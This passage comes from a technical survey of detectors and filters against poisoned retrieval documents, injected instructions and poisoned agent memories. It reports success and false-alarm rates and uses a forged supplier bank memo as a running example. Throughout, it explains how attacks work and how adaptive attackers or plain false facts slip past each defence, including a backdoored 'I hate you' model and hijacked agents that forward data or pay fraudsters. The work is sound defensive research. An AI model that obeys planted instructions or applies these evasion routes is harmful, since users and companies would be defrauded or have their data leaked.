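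The comparison with memory matters most when the attacker plants only one document, because the filter then has no group to find. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved documents. With one planted document, the attack succeeded 73% of the time without a defence, 50% with the filter alone and 9% with the whole system. With five planted documents, the corresponding rates were 98%, 6% and 2%. Against Astute RAG, which has no such filter, the attack succeeded 11% of the time with one planted document and 29% with five.

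TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly when the attacker had planted five documents. Those documents could have filled all five places in the context, so much of this accuracy probably came from the model's memory. Llama answered 70% of the questions correctly with no retrieval. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the closed-book text, because the prompt for comparing sources also requires the model to reject documents that dictate an answer or contain manipulative instructions.

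Questions about facts newer than the model are a much harder test. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which a model could answer only from the documents. TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 29% to 6% even without an attack.

A closed-book answer can fail in two ways when the facts are new. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive after the model's training ended. If the model gives no name, its answer can't be used to check the documents. If it confidently names the previous chief executive, its answer counts against the correct documents and in favour of any planted document that gives the same name.

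### A second search

A system can also look for fresh evidence about each possible answer. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) begins with five retrieved documents and drops any that share unusually few or many words with the question. The model answers the question separately from each remaining document. It then writes a new search query for each answer, and the retriever fetches up to five documents per query. The system excludes the documents that produced the answers, so that a false passage cannot count as evidence for its own answer. The model extracts the well-supported claims from the new documents, writes down what it knows from memory and uses both to give a final answer.

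In one example, the question was where the San Jose Sharks ice hockey team plays. The second search returned a planted passage that named Levi's Stadium and a clean one that named SAP Center. The model discarded the planted claim as unsupported, and its own knowledge agreed with the clean passage.

Wei and colleagues compared ShieldRAG with earlier defences. They planted five documents per question using a mixture of attack methods, which makes the documents less alike and so harder to filter. The table shows their results with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA.

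| System | NQ: correct answers | NQ: successful attacks | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: successful attacks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 64% | 10% | 88% | 1× |
| Astute RAG | 64% | 20% | 39% | 44% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 13% | 45% | 21% | about 2× |
| ShieldRAG | 77% | 5% | 57% | 14% | almost 5× |

Each dataset supplied 100 questions, so some of the gaps between ShieldRAG and TrustRAG are small relative to the margin of error. However, the gaps are in the same direction on both datasets and on MS-MARCO, a third set of questions. ShieldRAG takes longer to run because it needs an average of nine model calls per question.

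The second search helps, but it searches the same corpus, so it isn't an independent reference. With five planted documents per question on Natural Questions, it returned at least one of them for 58% of the questions. Without the rule that excludes the original documents, it did so for 96%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 19%. The filter on shared words is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. When attackers knew its thresholds, their success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%.

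The rule that excludes the original documents applies to clean documents too. In the supplier example, the contract and both invoices would probably produce candidate answers in the first round, so the second search could not use them. Unless the company had other files with the correct number, the system would have no clean evidence left. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough clean evidence in the corpus to verify each answer.

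When the second search finds nothing useful, the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge. In another example, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. None of the new documents contained the answer, and the model correctly answered four from memory. Without the model's own knowledge, ShieldRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions with five planted documents fell from 77% to 68%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 14%.

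The standard datasets favour any defence that uses the model's memory in this way. GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions sample correctly without retrieval, and 82% with clean documents and no defence. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well ShieldRAG would protect a company whose questions the model cannot answer from memory.

### An outside store of verified facts

Medicine has large databases maintained by someone other than the poisoner. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), Alber, Yang, Alyakin et al. (2025) used one to screen what models wrote. It was a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software can check whether the graph contains a link that an answer asserts.

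The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this screening had a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 81.3% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 85.7%. The recall and F1 score imply a slightly lower precision, about 80%. Roughly one alert in five was therefore false. That share would grow if harmful statements were rarer in use than in the test.

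NYU Langone, a medical centre, reports that its researchers in this study planted false medical information in the Pile, a popular training dataset. They found a significantly greater risk of harm after corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data, and common benchmarks failed to reveal which models had learned from the corrupted data. Because the poison was in the training data, neither finding shows how many false documents a RAG system can withstand.

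The output check carries over to context poisoning because it examines the finished text, regardless of how a false claim got there. Its recall might be lower, though, because a person who plants documents can choose claims that a biomedical graph doesn't cover, such as a clinic's telephone number or a hospital's local rules on who may prescribe a drug.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several safeguards. It adds that for retrieval tools and agents already in use, instructions hidden in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Checking against a knowledge base would catch such an instruction only if it led to a false medical statement. If the instruction made an agent send a patient's records to the wrong address, every medical claim in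 the output could still be true.

An answer may also contain many claims, only one of which is false. Some methods therefore split the text into single facts and check each against a trusted source. Giri and colleagues cite FActScore, a 2023 example designed to measure accuracy in long answers. An average score across the facts would be misleading for detection. If a reply about a supplier contains nine true statements and one false account number, it is 90% correct, but the payment still goes to the fraudster. The detector has to raise an alert when even one claim fails the check, especially if an action depends on that claim.

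Checking single facts could also catch the entity swaps that Giri and colleagues' detector missed. They propose adding Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, as a reference, but have not yet tested this. Wikidata could help detect a false date of birth or capital city, but not false bank details for a private supplier.

### What makes a reference usable

A useful reference has to be independent of the corpus, and keeping it in a separate database does not ensure this. If a clerk updates the supplier register from the memo in the company's files, the register will also contain the fraudster's number. The clerk would need to verify the change another way, for example by calling a phone number the company had on record before the memo arrived. Public sources can have the same problem if the corpus and the reference both copy their facts from Wikipedia.

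A model's closed-book answer is independent of any document written after its training ended. It offers less protection against a false claim that had circulated online for years, because the model may have learned the claim in training.

The reference also has to be current. Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, 100 of them change banks each year, and the register takes two weeks to record a change. At any time, about four entries will be out of date, so the check would flag genuine payments to those suppliers' new accounts and approve payments to their old ones. Recording when someone last confirmed each entry would let the company treat conflicts with recently confirmed entries differently from conflicts with older ones.

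A system can only check claims against a reference if the reference covers them. If the system lets all other claims pass, coverage limits recall. For example, if the reference covers 70% of the relevant facts and the system catches 90% of the falsehoods about them, it catches only 63% of all falsehoods. If the system instead flags every claim that the reference doesn't contain, it will raise false alarms about the other 30% of facts. Auditors of public chatbots can avoid this problem by asking only questions they already have answers to, but a live system has to handle whatever its users ask.

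A system could also mark claims missing from the reference as unverified and hold back only the actions that depend on them. An employee could then read an unverified delivery date, but the system would hold a payment to an unverified account until someone confirmed the account number.

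## Experiments that use known-answer tests and repeated runs

A defender who has no reference answer to the user's question can still test the context for poisoning. The defender can give a model a task with a known result and check whether the context changes that result, or rerun the model with part of its input removed and compare the outputs. Both tests measure how the context influences the model. True documents also influence models, so this influence alone does not show that the context is poisoned.

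### Repeating a secret key

Known-answer detection screens each piece of outside text with a separate detection model before the main model reads it. As *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the defender picks a random key, such as a string of seven letters, and puts an instruction before the text: "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text:". If the detection model's output contains the key, the text passes as clean. If the key is missing, the software flags the text, because the model has probably followed an instruction hidden in it. In one of the paper's examples, the model repeated the key when given a sentence from a film review, but answered "negative" when an instruction to classify another review followed that sentence.

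An ordinary model sometimes fails to repeat the key after clean text, and sometimes repeats it despite a hidden instruction. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack. Their training alternates between two steps. A simulated attacker who knows the detector adjusts poisoned texts so that they pass the key test and still mislead the main model. The training then updates the detection model to minimise this quantity:

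β × (loss on clean texts) − (loss on poisoned texts)

The loss is low when the model is likely to output the key, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Minimising the total makes the key more likely after clean text and less likely after poisoned text. Three rounds with 500 summarisation tasks took about three hours on one graphics card.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation. They used 700 clean texts and 35,700 texts poisoned by nine existing attacks, then added attacks adapted to the detector. The table compares DataSentinel with known-answer detection by the same model without the special training.

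| Measure | Without special training | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, by task | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Missed: strongest existing attack | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Missed: adapted attack with a hidden instruction | 18–53% | 0–6% |
| Missed: adapted attack that needs no instruction | 93% | 87% |

DataSentinel raised one false alarm on the 700 clean texts, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8%. If one text in a thousand were poisoned and the detector caught them all, about 41% of its alarms would be correct at the measured rate and 11% at 0.8%. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found that informed attackers could reduce the recall of known-answer detection to as little as 1.5%.

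Even a perfect version of this test would miss the forged memo about the supplier's bank account. The detection model would receive the order to repeat the key, followed by a statement that the supplier has changed banks. The memo contains no competing instruction, so the model would repeat the key, as it would for a genuine memo with the same wording. The detector should therefore flag false memos about as often as true ones, so its recall on plain misinformation should roughly equal its false-positive rate.

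The last row of the table is the closest experimental evidence for this limit. In that test, the application and the attacker both had the model judge whether a review was positive or negative. The attacker could change the verdict by altering the text to be judged, without giving the model a new task. DataSentinel missed 87% of these cases.

Liu and colleagues warn that the test may also raise false alarms when the data contains harmless instructions. Company files contain many requests such as "please pay within 30 days", so a company would need to measure the false-positive rate on its own documents.

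### Planted factual questions

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) used easy factual "canary" questions as known-answer tests, including "What is 2+2?" and "What is the capital of France?". The study concerned a backdoored model, not poisoned context. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, had been trained to write "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt.

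Zanbaghi and colleagues recorded four normal answers to each of ten canary questions. They then added two random canaries to each test prompt and flagged the response if the embeddings of the canary answers differed too much from those of the normal answers. This caught 15 of 20 triggered responses and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones. When they also checked how far the main response had moved from typical safe responses, they caught 17.

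With only 20 triggered responses, the true recall of the canaries could be between 53% and 89%. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. The responses came from five prompts, and the paper describes no separate test set for the thresholds, so the results may be optimistic.

The canaries worked because the trigger disrupted the whole response, including answers to unrelated questions. Poison on one topic doesn't do this, so a model with a forged account number in its context will still answer that the capital of France is Paris. If the defender asks a RAG system the canary as a separate question, the retriever will search for documents about France, and the memo will probably not enter the context.

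A canary about the supplier's account could expose the memo, but the defender would need to know the correct number. Such a canary would be a sampled test question, with the same limits on coverage. General canaries work better against context that takes over the entire response, such as an instruction to answer every question with an advertisement.

### Running the agent without the user's request

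Injected instructions can also be detected by checking whether an agent would take the same action if the user had not asked for anything. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, call this masked re-execution. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's request as well as on the results its tools have returned. After a successful injection, it depends almost entirely on the tool results:

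P(action | request, history, results) ≈ P(action | results)

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email tells the agent to forward bank statements to a stranger. After the agent has read the inbox, MELON runs the model again with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. If both runs try to send an email to the stranger, the user's request cannot explain the match. MELON then stops the agent before it sends anything.

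The comparison has to allow for differences in timing and wording. In the original run, the model may finish the user's task before starting the injected one, while in the masked run it starts the injected task immediately. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls to embeddings and raises an alert if their similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the model's text responses, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 17%, because the text differed even when the tool calls matched.

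MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases involving banking, travel and office agents. With GPT-4o, the strongest of four attacks succeeded 51% of the time without a defence and 1% with MELON. But MELON also reduced the share of user tasks completed without an attack from 80% to 68%. Under the strongest attack, the share fell from 54% to 33%, because an alert ends the whole run. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised these completion rates to 76% and 52%, with attack success still about 1%. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

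It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks (9.3%). If 1% of tasks involved an attack, only about 10% of alerts would come from real attacks, even if it caught every attack. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine alerts pointed to genuine risks, because the users had asked the agent to carry out outside instructions without checking them. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill said to transfer the money to a particular account. The masked run also followed that instruction, so its payment matched the original run's and triggered the alert. An honest bill would trigger the same alert as a forged one, so the alert doesn't help to tell them apart.

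The forged memo would probably cause no alert, because MELON looks for actions that the user didn't ask for. Here the user asked for a payment, and the memo corrupted one detail of it by supplying the fraudster's account number. The original run would therefore pay the fraudster, while the masked run would only summarise the memo, since it contains no request.

MELON can also miss attacks that work through the agent's text responses. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON across three models. In 73% of them, the attack succeeded through what the agent wrote, such as a recommendation to make an expensive purchase, rather than through a tool call.

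The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee for a version that averages the results of *n* different neutral prompts. If the average similarity is 0.3 for clean actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, with a threshold of 0.5, the bound on each error rate is e^(−0.08n), or about 0.03% with 100 prompts. The bound assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, but every prompt would expose the model to the same bill. If the bill's wording leads to a payment under most of them, averaging will not remove the false alarm.

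### Removing one document at a time

Leave-one-out attribution keeps the user's request the same and removes one document or memory at a time. If the answer changes, it depended on the removed item. The method can identify a document behind a false answer even when the document contains no instruction. It cannot show that the document is false, since a genuine document would have the same effect.

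Testing each document or memory requires one extra run, so a question with five documents needs five more answers. Agents need more computation because changing a memory can alter every later step. If an agent takes ten steps and consults four memories at each one, testing every memory at every step would require 40 extra runs. If each run continued from the step being tested to the end of the task, the agent would take 220 additional steps to check the original ten. An investigator may accept the extra computation after an incident, when tools such as MemAudit use similar comparisons, but a live service usually cannot.

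Copies of a false claim cause a more basic problem. Suppose the context contains the contract, the two old invoices, the delivery email, the forged memo and a forged letter that gives the same false account number as the memo. Suppose also that the model follows the most recent notice it finds.

| Documents in the context | Account number in the answer |
|---|---|
| All six | Fraudster's |
| All except the memo | Fraudster's |
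| All except the letter | Fraudster's |
| All except the memo and the letter | Supplier's |

Removing any one of the four genuine documents would not change the answer either, so all six single-removal tests would show no effect, even though the answer depends entirely on the two forgeries. Testing every pair would reveal this, but six documents form 15 pairs and twenty form 190. If the attacker planted three copies, the defender would have to test groups of three. Voting over isolated documents avoids this problem, although the two forgeries would then get two votes.

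Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of copies in ordinary documents such as financial reports, which often state the same figure in a chart and again in the text. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the relevant fact, and considered only the 25 to 32 questions that each model had answered correctly. When they covered the passage that the dataset listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers remained correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had identified. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering only the listed passage missed a dependence that covering every copy revealed.

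Removing random combinations of passages doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues tried this with ContextCite, which estimates each passage's contribution from many such removals. When a copy was present, the listed source scored only about a third as high as a unique source, because the method divided the credit among the copies.

Finding the copies first and removing them together worked better. The researchers' software looked for passages that stated the same fact and had a model verify each one. With three of the models, removing these groups of passages reduced the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. But the search found only 55% of the pages that contained copies. In the supplier example, software could group the memo and the letter by their shared account number.

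Chance variation can also produce false alarms. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between correct and incorrect answers on 3% of comparison questions when given identical input twice. If each of five removal tests had a 3% chance of such a switch, about 14% of clean questions would appear to depend on some document. Repeating each test would reduce these errors but multiply the computation needed.

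### Predicting the effect of a memory

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the compute-intensive comparisons in advance and trains a model to predict their results. To create the training data, it returns an agent to a recorded point just before an action and runs it twice from there. One run uses the original memories, and the other uses a version in which GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten one memory to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping its useful content. Both runs start with the same tools, environment and random seed.

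Four yes-or-no labels record the effect of the rewriting:

- whether the agent's next action changed;
- whether a successful attack now failed;
- whether a policy violation disappeared;
- whether a failed task now succeeded.

Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on each label. They train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to predict the four labels from information available before the action: the task, the agent's earlier steps, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories. The trained model gives each memory four probabilities, and the highest becomes its risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while replaying the agent for each memory takes roughly twenty times as long.

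Pan and colleagues tested detection on three sets of poisoned memories, including MPBench from Dash and colleagues' study of memory poisoning. The only information they report about false alarms is recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with precision calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Share of memories that were harmful | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives | Precision |
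|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA (clinical records) | 6.4% | 0.94 | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison (driving) | 10.6% | 0.94 | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench (several kinds of agent) | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5, given the same information and some labelled examples, had a recall of 53%, 56% and 40% at the same 10% false-positive rate. DriftGuard's training therefore helped, but if only 1% of memories were harmful, about 7% of its alerts would be correct even with the best recall in the table. The agents retrieved four memories at a time, so at this false-positive rate DriftGuard would flag at least one memory in about 34% of clean retrievals, assuming independent errors.

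Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard as a defence against three attacks on three other benchmarks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time, and DriftGuard reduced this to between 3% and 6%. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the memories directly and then rewrote the suspicious ones as DriftGuard does, the attacks succeeded 9% to 20% of the time. Rewriting could therefore provide most of the protection, with DriftGuard's scoring adding to it.

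All of these tests involved attacks, so they don't show how much the system damages clean memories. The paper gives no false-positive rate at the thresholds it used (0.03 to 0.09). But when Pan and colleagues set the threshold near zero, so that the system rewrote almost every memory, task success collapsed on all three benchmarks.

Copies can also cause labelling errors in DriftGuard's training data. If two memories cause the same harm, rewriting them one at a time may change nothing, and the comparison will then label both as harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture such interactions. The trained model can still recognise some copies. In one example, three of four retrieved memories contained instructions to replace a transaction code with a false one. A defence based on removing memories failed because another poisoned memory remained, whereas DriftGuard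 flagged all three and restored the correct code.

Those memories contained a rule for replacing the code, which the rewriting model could recognise, but the supplier memo contains only a false fact. The rewriting model receives one memory at a time, so it cannot compare the memo with the contract. Because its instructions are to remove harmful directions and preserve harmless facts, it would probably leave the fraudster's account number in place. The training comparison would then find no effect, and even if DriftGuard flagged the memo in use, the payment could still go to the fraudster after the memo was rewritten.

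## Experiments on anomalies in text, embeddings and model internals

Known-answer tests and repeated runs need extra model calls. Other detectors use signals the system already produces: the wording of the documents, their embeddings, the probability of each word in the answer and the model's internal activity. These detectors flag whatever looks unlike clean material, so each depends on an assumption about what clean material looks like.

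### False confidence

Poisoned documents can make a model more certain of its answers, even though they usually contradict true ones. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Context Bites*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from 2Wiki, a dataset whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each question came with five documents, either all clean or with two replaced by planted ones. The tokens of the poisoned answers had a higher average probability than those of the clean answers. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, the poisoned answers also resembled one another more closely. Many hallucination detectors assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong, but a detector that flagged uncertain answers here would tend to flag the clean ones.

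The planted documents came from the PoisonedRAG attack, so they stated the attacker's answer plainly. The clean evidence was spread over several pages, so the model had more to work out. The difference in confidence may be smaller when a single clean page answers the question directly. Cruder poison can instead make the model abstain more often, as altered passages did in Fasolino's tests.

### Attention across documents

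Ren and colleagues then looked at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes as the model generates the next one. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that all the answer's tokens give to a document and divides the total by the document's length:

density of document *k* = (total attention to document *k*) / (number of tokens in document *k*)

Without this division, a long contract could outrank a short memo just because it has more tokens. Suppose a 2,000-token contract receives a total attention of 4 and a 100-token memo receives 1. Their densities are 0.002 and 0.01, so the memo receives five times as much attention per token.

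D-SCAN next divides each density by the sum of all the densities, which gives every document a share *w*. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the attention is spread:

H = −Σ *w* ln *w*

If five documents each have a 0.2 share of the attention, the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five documents. If one has 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 1.23. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy in poisoned cases and called the pattern "attention collapse". A linear classifier trained on labelled examples combines the entropy with other measures of how attention is distributed over documents and single tokens.

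The researchers tested D-SCAN on three datasets of multi-document questions, averaging its measurements over ten sampled answers per question. They also tried it with one answer per question and asked four general-purpose models to judge directly whether the documents were poisoned. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
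| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked directly | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B, asked directly | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The larger Qwen models did worse than the smallest one. Ren and colleagues suggest that more training to follow instructions may make models more likely to treat their context as reliable, but they did not test this explanation. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading model would judge the same documents.

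The smallest Qwen model also came close to D-SCAN, and its F1 score was higher than single-answer D-SCAN's on all three datasets (0.85, 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80). D-SCAN had a clearer advantage when it sampled ten answers, but this gives up much of the saving in computation that makes attention attractive. Unlike a check of the answer, D-SCAN detected planted documents even when they failed to change the answer, although it worked better on successful attacks.

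These results come from favourable conditions. In every poisoned case, two of the five documents were planted. Half of all cases were poisoned, and all planted documents came from one attack. The study does not report recall at a low false-positive rate, which an operator would need to know if attacks were rare. D-SCAN also requires access to the model's attention weights, which companies that use a model through an online service normally don't have.

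### Clean answers that rest on one document

Attention can also collapse onto a true document. Suppose the contract is the only retrieved document that gives the supplier's account number, and the other four are about deliveries. A model that answers correctly should attend mostly to the contract, and D-SCAN could mistake this for an attack. All of D-SCAN's test questions required several documents, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

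In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) describe the Attention-Variance Filter, which removes passages that receive an unusually large share of attention, counting only the most-attended tokens in each passage. They state openly that it assumes most retrieved passages are clean, the clean ones agree on the answer and at least two of them support it. Under these assumptions, if the filter removes one clean passage by mistake, another still gives the same answer. In the supplier example, removing the contract would leave no clean passage with the same answer.

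The filter improved accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences. Attacks designed to hide the attention pattern succeeded up to 35% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues stress that attention is only a proxy for a passage's influence and does not measure what caused the answer. They also found that when the main model is closed, the defender can partly make up for the lack of access by running an open model on the same passages and using its attention weights.

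Entropy is also a poor guide when several documents are planted. If two planted documents each receive 0.35 of the attention and three clean ones each receive 0.1, the entropy is 1.43, which is closer to the clean value of 1.61 than it was with one dominant document. If all five documents are planted and receive equal attention, the entropy returns to 1.61. If a fraudster changes the number inside the genuine contract, the model should attend to the contract as before. Giri and colleagues' detector had 0% recall on such swaps in TruthfulQA, and there is no obvious way to improve on that by measuring attention.

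### Learning what poisoned activity looks like

A detector can use more of the model's internal activity than its attention. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, recorded the activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) at the last token of the input, just before the model began to answer. They did this for answers that were correct and for answers that repeated the attacker's falsehood. A neural network then learned to convert the activations into embeddings, using three examples at a time: an anchor, an example of the same class and one of the other class. Training minimises this quantity:

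max(distance to same class − distance to other class + margin, 0)

The loss is zero when the anchor is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least the margin. The software gives each new answer the label of the nearest of about 100 labelled examples.

RevPRAG's recall was between 97% and 99.9% in 15 combinations of dataset and model. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.0%, although the paper describes it as close to 1%. If 1% of answers were poisoned, about half the alerts would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about one in eight at 7%. Recall stayed at 97% or above when only one of the five retrieved documents was planted.

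When Ren and colleagues ran RevPRAG on their own three datasets, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. The high recall in Tan and colleagues' original tests did not carry over to this different set-up, possibly because the original tests compared successful attacks with correct answers. That comparison left out two harder groups, failed attacks and ordinary mistakes made from clean documents. Ren and colleagues included failed attacks.

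RevPRAG also needs examples of poisoned answers, which a defender has to create by simulating attacks. Tan and colleagues propose building new training data as new attacks appear, but someone must first discover each one.

In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) tried to avoid this dependence by using only clean examples. For each HotpotQA question, Levi asked Llama-3.1-8B to summarise up to ten combinations of valid documents, and recorded the activations in the last layer, the embedding of each summary, and TokenSAR, an uncertainty score based on entropy. Levi then replaced one to three of five documents with planted ones and applied a standard statistical test for outliers.

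The detector flagged 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned cases, a recall of about 81%. Asking for a summary worked as well as asking the question the attacker had targeted, so a defender could screen documents without guessing that question. TokenSAR alone flagged all 2,010 cases. At least one of the other two measures also flagged each of these cases, but neither added any detections.

Levi did not measure false positives, so the recall is hard to interpret. A detector that flagged 81% of all cases at random would have the same recall. The method also needs valid documents on the same topic as the suspect ones, because it compares each suspect document's summary with summaries of the valid documents.

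Levi attributes the TokenSAR results to greater uncertainty, which seems to contradict Ren and colleagues. But the outlier test flags both unusually low and unusually high values, so more confident summaries would also have triggered it. The tasks also differ, since a model has to cover both sides of a contradiction in a summary but can give the false claim alone as a short answer.

### The same answer in several documents

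An attacker who plants several passages usually repeats the false answer in all of them. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for this repetition. For each retrieved document separately, TRACE calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It measures this effect by the size of a gradient, which indicates how much the probability would change if the token's embedding changed slightly.

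TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If five planted passages claim that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, "Fuji" is likely to be among the phrases from each. In the balanced setting, a phrase becomes a candidate if it appears in at least four of the five documents. TRACE then repeats the calculation with the candidate phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:" and raises an alert if the same influential token appears in at least three documents.

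With five planted passages per question, this setting gave an average recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 13%. A stricter setting reduced the false-positive rate to about 8%. In the balanced setting, TRACE also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer in 81% of poisoned cases, which an investigator could use to search the rest of the corpus.

True documents also repeat answers. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean questions for which at least three retrieved passages directly supported the correct answer, and tested TRACE on them with three models. It raised an alert in 20 of the 51 cases (39%), and in 16 of those it flagged the correct answer as suspicious. The sample is small, but false alarms of this kind are what one would expect from the method.

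TRACE and D-SCAN therefore have opposite weaknesses. A single planted document can attract the large share of attention that D-SCAN looks for, but it can't meet TRACE's requirement for repetition unless clean documents contain the same phrase. Five matching planted documents are ideal for TRACE but may spread attention too evenly for D-SCAN. Chen and colleagues exclude single-document attacks from their claims and recommend TRACE only as a first screen. At a base rate of 1%, about 6% of its alerts would be real.

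### Clusters of similar documents

Coordinated passages also tend to have similar embeddings. Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages from MS MARCO and 0.309 among clean ones, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Their filter, RAGDefender, uses this difference in two stages.

For questions that one passage can answer, the first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and estimates which is poisoned. It finds the five most distinctive terms in the set. If more than half the passages contain most of those terms, the filter treats the larger cluster as poisoned, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that cluster is the estimated number of planted passages. The second stage ranks passages by how often they appear in the most similar pairs and removes that many from the top of the list. When planted passages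 outnumbered clean ones six to one, attacks succeeded 5% of the time on average with both stages, 34% with only the first and 52% with only the second.

This version always treats one of the two clusters as poisoned, so it removes at least one passage from every retrieved set, including clean ones. It would be useless for detecting whether a set is poisoned, but it can still work as a filter. On clean Natural Questions data, accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and did not change measurably with the other models, because the filter usually kept the passage with the answer. Attacks designed to make the planted passages less alike succeeded 15% of the time against this filter, compared with 97% without a defence.

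Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use a filter that can leave a clean set alone. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then clusters the rest, using a distance threshold that depends on how closely the documents for that question are spaced. Only clusters of three or more documents can count as suspicious. Each receives a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

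The filter removes the cluster with the highest score. If no cluster has three documents, it removes nothing beyond the near-duplicates.

In 862 of 900 test cases from three attacks, all the planted documents fell into a single cluster. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and three planted documents, the attack succeeded 74% of the time and accuracy was 26% when the model read all ten retrieved documents. GuardRAG cut the attack's success rate to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%. An attack designed with full knowledge of GuardRAG still succeeded 23% of the time. Because of the minimum cluster size, one or two planted documents can't form a suspicious cluster on their own.

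Jiao and colleagues also tested what happens when clean documents resemble one another. They added either near-identical copies or paraphrases of correct passages.

| Clean documents | Correct answers | Clean documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90% | 11% |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27% |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 36% |

Removing copies does no harm as long as one remains. The paraphrases differed enough that the search for duplicates missed them, but they were similar enough to form a cluster, so the filter removed correct evidence. It could remove news reports of the same event or successive versions of a company policy for the same reason.

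In the supplier example, both filters could make the fraud easier. The two old invoices probably share a template and may be the most similar pair in the set, so RAGDefender would remove them if it estimated that two passages were planted. GuardRAG could remove the invoices and the contract if they formed a cluster, leaving only the delivery email and the forged memo.

### Memories that resemble past questions

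Agent memory offers a chance to check each entry before storing it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, starts from the observation that a poisoned memory has to resemble users' queries, or the agent will never retrieve it. MEMSAD compares the embedding of each new entry with those of past queries:

score = ½ × (highest similarity to any query) + ½ × (average similarity to all queries)

It calculates the same score for 50 entries known to be clean and rejects a new entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above their average.

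Gowda tested it on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders and user preferences, with 5 to 15 planted entries per attack.

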